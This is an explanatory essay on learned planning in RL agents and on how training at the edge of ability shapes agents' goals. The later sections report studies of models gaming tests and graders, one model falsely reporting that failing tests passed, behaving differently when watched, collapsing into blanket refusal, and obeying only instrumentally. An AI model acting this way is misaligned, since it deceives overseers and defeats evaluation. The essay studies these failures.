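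This is planning in a fairly full sense, since the network represents alternative routes, rejects those that fail and acts on the one left. The parameters that extend a path encode where a push moves a box, which is part of a world model. Here the researchers found parts of a world model in use, whereas the theorems about world models show only that an observer could recover one from a capable agent's choices. The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for networks that search internally.

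Taufeeque and colleagues got the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level by making its path-extending parameters 1.4 times as large. It is still a narrow planner, because those parameters describe movement on a grid and nothing suggests that the network could use them to plan anything else. Wentworth's general-purpose search is a much stronger ability because it takes any problem from a wide class.

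### Where the Sokoban levels came from

Both teams trained their agents on the same 900,000 levels, which Guez and colleagues had made with a random generator. Each level has four boxes, and the set of levels did not change as the agents improved. The set is finite, but large and varied enough to count as a fixed broad distribution. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps, with at most 120 steps per attempt, so it made at least 2 million attempts, or more than two per level on average.

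A network can therefore learn to plan without an adaptive curriculum or training that never saturates. The agent's internal plans mostly formed within the first 50 million steps, when it also began to benefit from extra time. By the end of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels from the same generator, so it could learn little more from most of them.

Planning may have required a variety of training levels. Guez and colleagues trained the same network on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels. With only 1,000, it solved a smaller share even of the levels it trained on. They suggest that a large collection provides a "natural curriculum", like the implicit one that Cobbe and colleagues proposed for video games. Guez and colleagues measured how many levels the network solved and did not look for plans, so we don't know how many levels planning requires.

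Sokoban also suits planning unusually well. Random layouts offer few shortcuts, and Vendrov expected search to be worth the computation in such cases. The network's design may also help, since it can run its results through the same layers again and its memory is shaped like the board. These features can't be the whole explanation, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a more ordinary design, which does not reuse its layers this way. But it is still unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

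Adaptive curricula might still produce planning sooner, or produce plans that reach further ahead. Guez and colleagues made their medium-difficulty levels by generating random ones and keeping those that a trained agent had failed ten times in a row. This resembles one round of a search for failures, although the agent that failed was not the one being trained. The published results for networks trained on these levels are again only scores, with 91.5% or 94% of the levels solved, depending on the design.

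### Search that programmers wrote

An agent can plan because its network learned to or because programmers wrote a planner around the network. AlphaZero is the second kind, as is MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns its world model instead of starting with the rules. The Sokoban network has no hand-written search or separate world model, so it is a better test of what training can produce.

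The hand-written search adds a great deal of playing strength. In a chess tournament reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), AlphaZero was rated 1777 when it played its network's top-ranked move without search, and 2470 when it also ran 400 simulations. A gap of 693 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 98%. Leela Chess Zero, a program built on the same principles, rose from 2292 to 2858 with search.

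Programmed planning also helps on unfamiliar tasks. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) compared MuZero with an agent that was as similar as possible but had no world model or search. Both trained on the same 500 levels of each Procgen video game, and MuZero did better on new levels. After 30 million frames, it also surpassed earlier results from agents trained for 200 million frames, including some that used Prioritized Level Replay to choose their levels. So a planning agent trained on fixed levels did better than agents that trained on adaptively chosen levels but didn't plan, although the agents differed in many other ways.

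These results support one premise of the argument for planning, that a planner can earn more reward on varied tasks. They don't show that varied tasks would lead a network to learn to plan, because MuZero's designers built in the search. MuZero also uses its world model during training, so some of its advantage may come from that rather than from looking ahead as it plays.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

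Leela's network can play without the search, well enough that researchers have asked whether it looks ahead by itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with 109 million parameters. This version is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it keeps at a particular square.

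They started from 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker network could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those, and kept only ones that Leela solved. This left about 22,500. In each solution, Leela makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. If Leela looks ahead, it should already represent the third move while choosing the first.

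To find out which squares mattered, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into Leela's processing of the original. If this made the correct move less likely, that square must have carried important information.

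Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Excluding squares with an obvious role, such as the one where the first move lands, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

One *attention head*, a component that moves information between squares, often carries this information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set the number that controls this connection to zero, leaving about 1.5 million other such numbers unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. *Understanding the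 learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) later identified more attention heads that are involved.

This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions, but weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether Leela compares it with other lines. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so the network may rely on heuristics in most ordinary positions.

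Leela's look-ahead is also hard to attribute to self-play. The training positions came from self-play games, but the network learned to match the moves that a hand-written search had favoured in those positions. It was therefore imitating a planner, whereas the Sokoban network learned only from rewards. An earlier network had played the games, so the positions did not adapt to this network's progress.

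### When heuristics override look-ahead

A network that looks ahead may still not act on what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move Leela would have played if processing had stopped there. In many puzzles, Leela would have played the winning move at an intermediate layer but ended up with a different one. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 that Leela solved.

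Leela's look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, the same squares and the same attention head mattered, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy. About 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in most cases Leela chose a quiet move instead. Almost half of the lines ended in checkmate.

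The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. To test whether this preference explained the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

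The training objective did not favor safe moves in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training examples on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. Such positions had probably never come up in training. In the games Leela trained on, safe moves usually worked, and the network played the same way in these puzzles.

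A similar gap in training may explain KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones. A task-setter that searched for failures might find positions where cautious play loses and add them to the training set. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted a trained network without retraining it, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on more such positions would weaken the habit or only teach the network exceptions.

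### Strong chess without self-play

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own chess network, without self-play. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a chess program with a hand-written search, to estimate the value of every legal move in every position. This gave them a fixed dataset of 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, and it plays the move with the highest predicted value.

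The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues had a tournament rating of 2299, close to that of Leela's network playing its preferred moves. It reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised the solutions. The researchers caution against direct comparisons between these programs, which differ in their training and in how much of a game's history they see. Still, a network does not need self-play or an adaptive curriculum to play chess very well without a programmed search.

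It is less clear whether the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues plans. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may look ahead internally, because it resembles Leela in design and strength. Ruoss and colleagues measured its accuracy and playing strength, which don't show whether it plans. Like Leela, it learned from a planner's output, in this case Stockfish's. Stockfish did better, with a rating of 2711 and 99.8% of the puzzles solved, so the network only partly reproduced the results of search.

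### Language models

The evidence from language models is suggestive but harder to interpret. Bush and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, corrects itself partway through its written reasoning, and compare this to how the Sokoban agent revises its plans. But written reasoning is only behaviour, and a model can write down a plan without following it or follow one it has not written down.

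There is also some evidence of planning inside language models. Jenner and colleagues cite 2023 work by Pal and colleagues, who could partly predict a language model's later words from its activations at an earlier word. Pal and colleagues did not focus on whether this information influenced what the model wrote next. Other researchers have traced causes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, but Taufeeque and colleagues note that those explanations apply only to particular prompts. Taufeeque and colleagues base their account of the Sokoban network on its parameters, which are the same for every input. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents pursue goals through internal optimization.

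Researchers could learn little about adaptive training from even a clear case of planning in a language model. A model first learns from human text, which is full of people's plans. Developers may then train it on fixed sets of problems, on problems they select by the model's success rate, or on both. Planning in the finished model could come from any of these stages. To separate them, researchers would have to train one copy of a pretrained model on fixed tasks and another on adaptive ones, and look for planning before and after training.

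### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained the same network design, with the same amount of computing, on both adaptive and fixed tasks and then looked for internal plans. Guez and colleagues came closest by training a single design on different numbers of levels, but the levels never adapted, and they measured success on new levels.

Sokoban would be a practical setting for the comparison, since the level generator, the network and the probes already exist. The probes alone would not be enough. They predict what the agent will do, so they could score higher for an agent with more regular habits, even if it planned no better. Interventions and tests with extra thinking time would help rule this out.

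| System | Training regime | Evidence of planning | What it shows about adaptive and fixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Fixed broad distribution of 900,000 random levels | Probes read its plans, interventions change them, and extra time improves them | Planning can develop without an adaptive curriculum |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | Programmers wrote the search | Nothing about whether self-play teaches a network to plan |
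| MuZero in the Procgen test by Anand and colleagues | Fixed set of 500 levels per game | Programmers wrote the search, but the world model is learned | Planning helps on new levels, but training did not produce the search |
| Leela's network | Imitation of a programmed search, on games from an earlier network's self-play | Look-ahead along one line of play, which heuristics sometimes override | Little, because the network had a planner to imitate |
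| Chess network of Ruoss and colleagues | Fixed collection of human games with Stockfish's estimates | Strong play, with no test that separates planning from heuristics | Strong chess without programmed search does not require self-play |
| XLand agents | Adaptive curriculum | Trial and error that a general rule could explain | Adaptive tasks can produce general behaviour without clear signs of planning |
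| Language models | Human text, then fixed tasks, adaptive tasks or both | Self-correction in written reasoning and partial evidence from activations | Nothing yet, because the stages are mixed |

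## What training at the edge of ability does to an agent's goals

An agent can become much better at choosing actions without any change in its goals. People who worry about training on ever harder tasks often fail to separate three claims: that such training makes an agent better at planning, that it makes the agent pursue reward by any means, and that it gives the agent a goal without limit.

An agent can get better at planning without acquiring an unbounded goal. In Go, for example, AlphaZero earns the same +1 whether it wins by half a point or by fifty. If one move wins 95% of games by a narrow margin and another wins 90% by a huge one, an agent trained only on wins and losses learns to prefer the first, and better planning helps it find such moves more reliably. It can keep improving over millions of games without learning to take more territory than it needs to win.

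A capped reward doesn't guarantee restrained behaviour, though. An agent with a 99% chance of success can still gain by raising it to 99.9%, and outside a board game it might spend a lot of money or computing power to do so. If each extra hour of work reduces its reward by 0.02, the agent does best to stop, because it can gain at most 0.01 in expected reward by continuing. The restraint comes from this penalty, which a simple pass-or-fail task doesn't include.

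*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task or its grader, for example by editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. A model can learn to do this as a simple heuristic, without planning, and a skilled planner might never do it.

### The argument from strain

Before reinforcement learning, a language model has many dispositions that it picked up from human text and earlier training. It may tend to tell the user when it is stuck, leave test files alone, or stop once the job is done. On easy tasks, attempts with and without these habits score the same. On tasks that the model solves once in 50 attempts, a habit that uses up time or rules out an option could make the difference between success and failure. A curriculum that always keeps the model at the edge of its ability could therefore eventually remove every disposition that doesn't raise the score, including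 a limited goal or a habit of stopping.

Training at the edge of ability selects against a disposition only if that disposition lowers the score, so a harmless habit such as writing polite comments in code could survive however hard the tasks are. Whether honesty lowers the score depends on the grader and on the difficulty of the task. Suppose an exploit fools the grader in 30% of attempts. Cheating then raises the model's success rate fifteenfold on tasks it solves honestly 2% of the time, but lowers it on tasks it solves honestly 75% of the time. If the grader has no flaw, cheating earns no reward at any difficulty.

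The 2026 essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers, as guesses, two more specific explanations of why language models cheat. In the first, a model runs out of legitimate ideas during training. It could report that it is stuck, but many training environments have no simulated user to report to, so only continuing can earn a reward. Some environments do reward giving up, for instance when the file to be edited doesn't exist. But if those cases are all short, the model can learn that giving up after hours of work is never rewarded. Environments from different suppliers may also reward different ways of going back to the user, which would make continuing the one habit that works nearly everywhere. The essay acknowledges that it has no direct evidence about how good the simulated users are.

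The second explanation is that repeated failure puts a model into a state resembling desperation, which makes cheating more likely. If the model fails most of its training tasks, this state may be present even when it succeeds honestly, and training would reinforce the state along with the honest behavior. The essay supports this with an experiment in which researchers told a model that it could write code just to satisfy faulty tests, discarded every attempt that did so, and trained a model on the honest attempts. The trained model still cheated far more than before. This shows that honest-looking examples can pass on a tendency to cheat, but the tendency in this experiment came from an instruction rather than from difficult tasks.

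### What the evidence on "desperation" covers

The claim about desperation comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with various emotions and identified the activation pattern for each emotion. They then gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and faded once a cheating solution passed. Adding this pattern to the model's activations increased cheating, while adding the "calm" pattern reduced it.

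The experiments tested a finished model on impossible tasks. They did not measure what happens during training, or compare tasks solved 2% of the time with easier ones. In the full paper, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activations. The activation patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current text, although the model can draw on earlier ones.

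A follow-up suggests that desperation may not be the best name for the cause. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, to find a pattern for a task going badly, and none of the stories involved cheating. On one impossible coding task, the model Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the "going badly" pattern cut this to 39%, while subtracting a desperation pattern cut it only to 64%. Subtracting twice as much of the "going badly" pattern ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

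The link varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. The changes made to Qwen's activations were about ten times larger than the natural rise before it cheats, so natural variation probably explains only part of its cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on hard tasks could strengthen the path from failure to cheating if the cheating earns a reward, but they did not train any models to test this.

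### Easier tasks or better graders

If strain causes cheating, an obvious remedy is to train on easier tasks, perhaps ones that the model solves about once in four attempts. This would not weaken the learning signal, because rewards vary far more at a success rate of 25% than at 2%. But the model would no longer practise the hardest tasks. Users value a model that keeps looking after the obvious approaches have failed, so a developer whose model gave up sooner could lose customers.

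When people first proposed this remedy, critics pointed out that nobody had compared how much models cheat after training at different success rates. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) have since made such a comparison in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with other language models as graders. Some graders accepted certain non-answers, such as a single bracket. The model almost never wrote these by itself, so the researchers first taught it to do so occasionally. They then trained it either on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, or on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time.

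In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model learned to exploit the grader on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On a hard problem, a non-answer that the grader accepts is often the only rewarded attempt in its group, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which may have contributed to the difference.

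This supports the argument from strain, with two qualifications. First, hard problems led to cheating only when the grader had a flaw. One grader rejected almost all non-answers, and the model never learned to exploit it at either difficulty. Second, a 17% success rate is far above the 2 or 3% that laboratories accept, so moving to tasks with a 25% success rate might not be enough.

The order of tasks can also affect how soon a model starts cheating widely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts cheated. Runs that went from easy to hard problems reached this point sooner than many others, perhaps because correct solutions were too rare on the late, hard problems to compete with cheating. Runs with more attempts per problem also reached it sooner, which is a drawback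 for training at low success rates, where many attempts are needed. *SimHack* used fixed orders, so its results are only indirect evidence about adaptive curricula. It also found orders that delayed widespread cheating by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

In *FrogNano* (2026), a program wrote new coding tasks each round to match the agent's current ability. The agent's benchmark score rose from 49.1% to 61.5%, while attempts to cheat stayed at or below 3% and the surrounding software blocked all of them. Training at the edge of ability therefore need not make cheating common if cheating is never rewarded. Secure environments may also improve behavior beyond the training tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also behaved worse on other tests, and training in environments without the flaws that allowed cheating reduced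 this effect.

Selecting tasks for difficulty also selects faulty ones, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* notes that about a third of the official solutions in FrontierMath, a carefully reviewed set of mathematics problems, contained an error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks have a wrong answer key, so models rarely pass them, and 100 of the sound tasks have a success rate below 5%. Faulty tasks then make up 5% of the whole set but a third of the tasks that appear hard. Requiring at least one success in 64 attempts removes many faulty tasks, but tends to keep those a model can pass by cheating.

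Repairing graders also has limits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that models trained on realistic regulations kept finding new exploits after earlier ones were closed. The models ran out of exploits much sooner when the loopholes had been planted deliberately.

In tests, finished models cheated more on some harder tasks and less on others. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more at word and number puzzles as the puzzles got harder. But the models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) cheated less on a harder programming benchmark, apparently because cheating was harder there too.

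### Is reinforcement learning itself to blame?

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning damages an agent's goals at any level of task difficulty. Imitating human text keeps a model close to what people do, while rewards reinforce whatever raises the score. If so, easier tasks would only slow the damage. In the *Physics of RL* model, variety alone can also cause a habit of reasoning about reward to take over.

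*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested how readily models learn to exploit flaws that nobody points out to them. Its four controlled environments each contained a different loophole:

- Rules that the model could follow only when a situation looked like a test.
- An automatic measure of quality that rewarded copied text.
- A score field that the model could change.
- A self-assessment in which the model gained by overstating how often it was right.

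The models often learned the exploits. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only the usual scores could have missed the problem. Some exploits carried over to other environments, though in limited ways. Exploits also spread to models trained on a cheating model's outputs. In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it from another model's outputs.

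That persistence is some evidence that reinforcement learning itself is at fault. But every environment had a loophole, and the experiments did not compare levels of difficulty, so the results fit the faulty-grader explanation just as well.

### Whether a habit of stopping survives

Whether a model learns to stop and say "I don't know" depends on how training rewards it. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −λ. For a model with success rate p, the expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is better than stopping only if λ is below p/(1 − p). With no penalty for wrong answers, answering is always at least as good as stopping, so training will tend to remove the habit of stopping.

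In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this rule on a small model that answered 70% of school mathematics problems correctly, which puts the threshold at about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up saying "I don't know" to nearly everything. A penalty of about 2.9 was also slightly above the threshold, but the model kept answering. The paper attributes this to practice, which can raise the success rate before the habit of answering dies out.

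At the edge of ability, a small penalty or reward can upset this balance. For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, the threshold is 0.02, so a penalty of 0.03 makes it better never to try. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar collapse in agents that answer questions by searching for information. When refusing earned a reward of just 0.05, the agents refused 99.9% of questions.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training set worked better. Without them, the search agents refused 0.5% of the time. When 20% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agents refused 29% of the time, and accuracy fell from 47% to 43%. At 30%, accuracy fell to 31%.

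Adaptive curricula make this problem worse even without strain. XLand's screening, PAIRED and most filters for language models try to remove impossible tasks, where stopping is the right answer. A developer who wants an agent to recognise such tasks has to put some back and reward the agent for stopping. Ordinary training may not do this enough. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which training for reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should.

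### A task-setter that exposes a wrong goal

An adaptive curriculum can also help an agent learn the intended goal. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. A mouse that always finds cheese in the top left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner rather than to find the cheese. Moving the cheese reveals the mistake, so a task-setter that searches for failures may move it.

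*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this precise with two theorems. Call a level *revealing* if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward. Let α be the share of training levels that are revealing, and let ε be the largest allowed gap between the trained agent's average reward and the best possible average. Since total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each revealing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training on a fixed distribution may produce this agent.

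The damage appears after training. If a share β of the new levels is revealing and the agent loses more than C on each of them by pursuing the wrong goal, its average loss is more than β × C. For example, with 1% revealing levels in training and a tolerance of 2%, training could produce an agent that always goes to the corner. If 90% of later mazes are revealing and the agent loses more than 0.8 in each, its average loss is more than 0.72 out of a possible 1. The theorem proves that this can happen but gives no estimate of how often it will.

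The other theorem concerns training that minimises the agent's worst-case regret. When the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and so has no regret. If training brings worst-case regret down to ε, regret is at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mix of levels the agent meets later, however rare they were in training. When the agent can't see everything, this bound rises by the regret that no policy could avoid, as in the T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues.

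The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of maze. The last column of the table shows how large the share of revealing levels had to be before agents trained on random levels began to learn the intended goal.

| Maze | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Revealing levels | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is elsewhere | About 10% |
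| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and dish are apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | There are 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

The example of keys and chests shows how an agent could learn to pursue something without limit. Ordinary training levels had three keys and ten chests, so every key was useful and an agent could do well by collecting as many as possible. In a level with ten keys and three chests, the same agent wastes time on keys it doesn't need. The number of chests always limited how many keys were useful, but that limit hardly ever mattered during training.

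The researchers compared random sampling with two methods that favour high-regret levels, Robust PLR and ACCEL. They varied the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none and all. Each method took the best achievable reward on a level to be either the highest reward the agent had earned there or the exact value, which a separate algorithm calculated.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based agents learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels were revealing, and some learned it with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret largely avoided the wrong goal in all three mazes, even when one level in 100,000 was revealing. It picked out these rare levels and trained on them far more often than it would have by chance.

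The methods sometimes failed. Robust PLR can only replay levels that turn up at random, so it could not help when none of them was revealing. ACCEL could still avoid the wrong goal, but only if its edits could create revealing levels, for example by moving the cheese. Estimated regret caused a worse failure with the keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling. The agent rarely earned a high reward by luck on levels with few chests, so ACCEL underestimated the reward achievable on those levels and passed them over.

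Laboratories that select tasks by success rate may not get the same protection. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores zero whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so a filter based on variance would reject those mazes as too hard. The researchers did not test such methods.

The theorems also assume that the reward is accurate on revealing levels. A model that fools its grader earns full reward and has zero measured regret, so the task-setter would treat the task as mastered. The method can therefore correct a wrong goal learned from accurate rewards, but it can't detect reward hacking.

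### Building safety into the curriculum

Good behaviour is also hard to define when many agents train by self-play in a rich simulated world. The designers might reward agents for gathering virtual food because competing for it teaches them to reason and cooperate. Gathering resources would help in almost every situation, so the agents might learn to value it for its own sake. Brief training on a real job afterwards might not change this. Instead of giving up a goal that training had reinforced for a very long time, an agent could make one extra inference, that obeying now will bring more resources later.

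Developers could try to prevent this by teaching obedience from early in training. Human characters in the simulation would give instructions, with large rewards for following them and large penalties for ignoring them. Many instructions would conflict with what the agents already tend to do, so that agents could not obey just by gathering resources. However, agents might obey only to get the reward, which is the same failure one step earlier. Starting early should help because the agents' existing goals would be less established, but nobody has shown that it is enough. An automatic check might also reward agents for following an instruction literally while missing its purpose.

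Designers could also change the structure of the agents' world. They could pair a powerful agent that sees little with a weaker one that sees more, so that following instructions is useful to both. They could use competition only until the agents had acquired general skills, then move them to simpler tasks that are easier to supervise. If a group of agents is more capable than any one of them, designers could limit the group's size or how much its members communicate.

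Open-ended training is hard to predict because nobody chooses its later tasks in advance. Even in hide-and-seek, which has only a handful of boxes and ramps, the designers did not foresee the last two stages. A safety review before training can't cover tasks that don't exist yet, and a review afterwards may come too late to change what the agent has learned.

One reply is that the process that generates new tasks can also generate safety tests. At each stage, a task-setter could look for situations in which the agent ignores an instruction, exceeds a limit or fails to stop, and the agent could then train on them. Unlike a fixed set of tests, this search would improve along with the agent. But someone would still have to write a reward that detects these failures in situations nobody has seen before.
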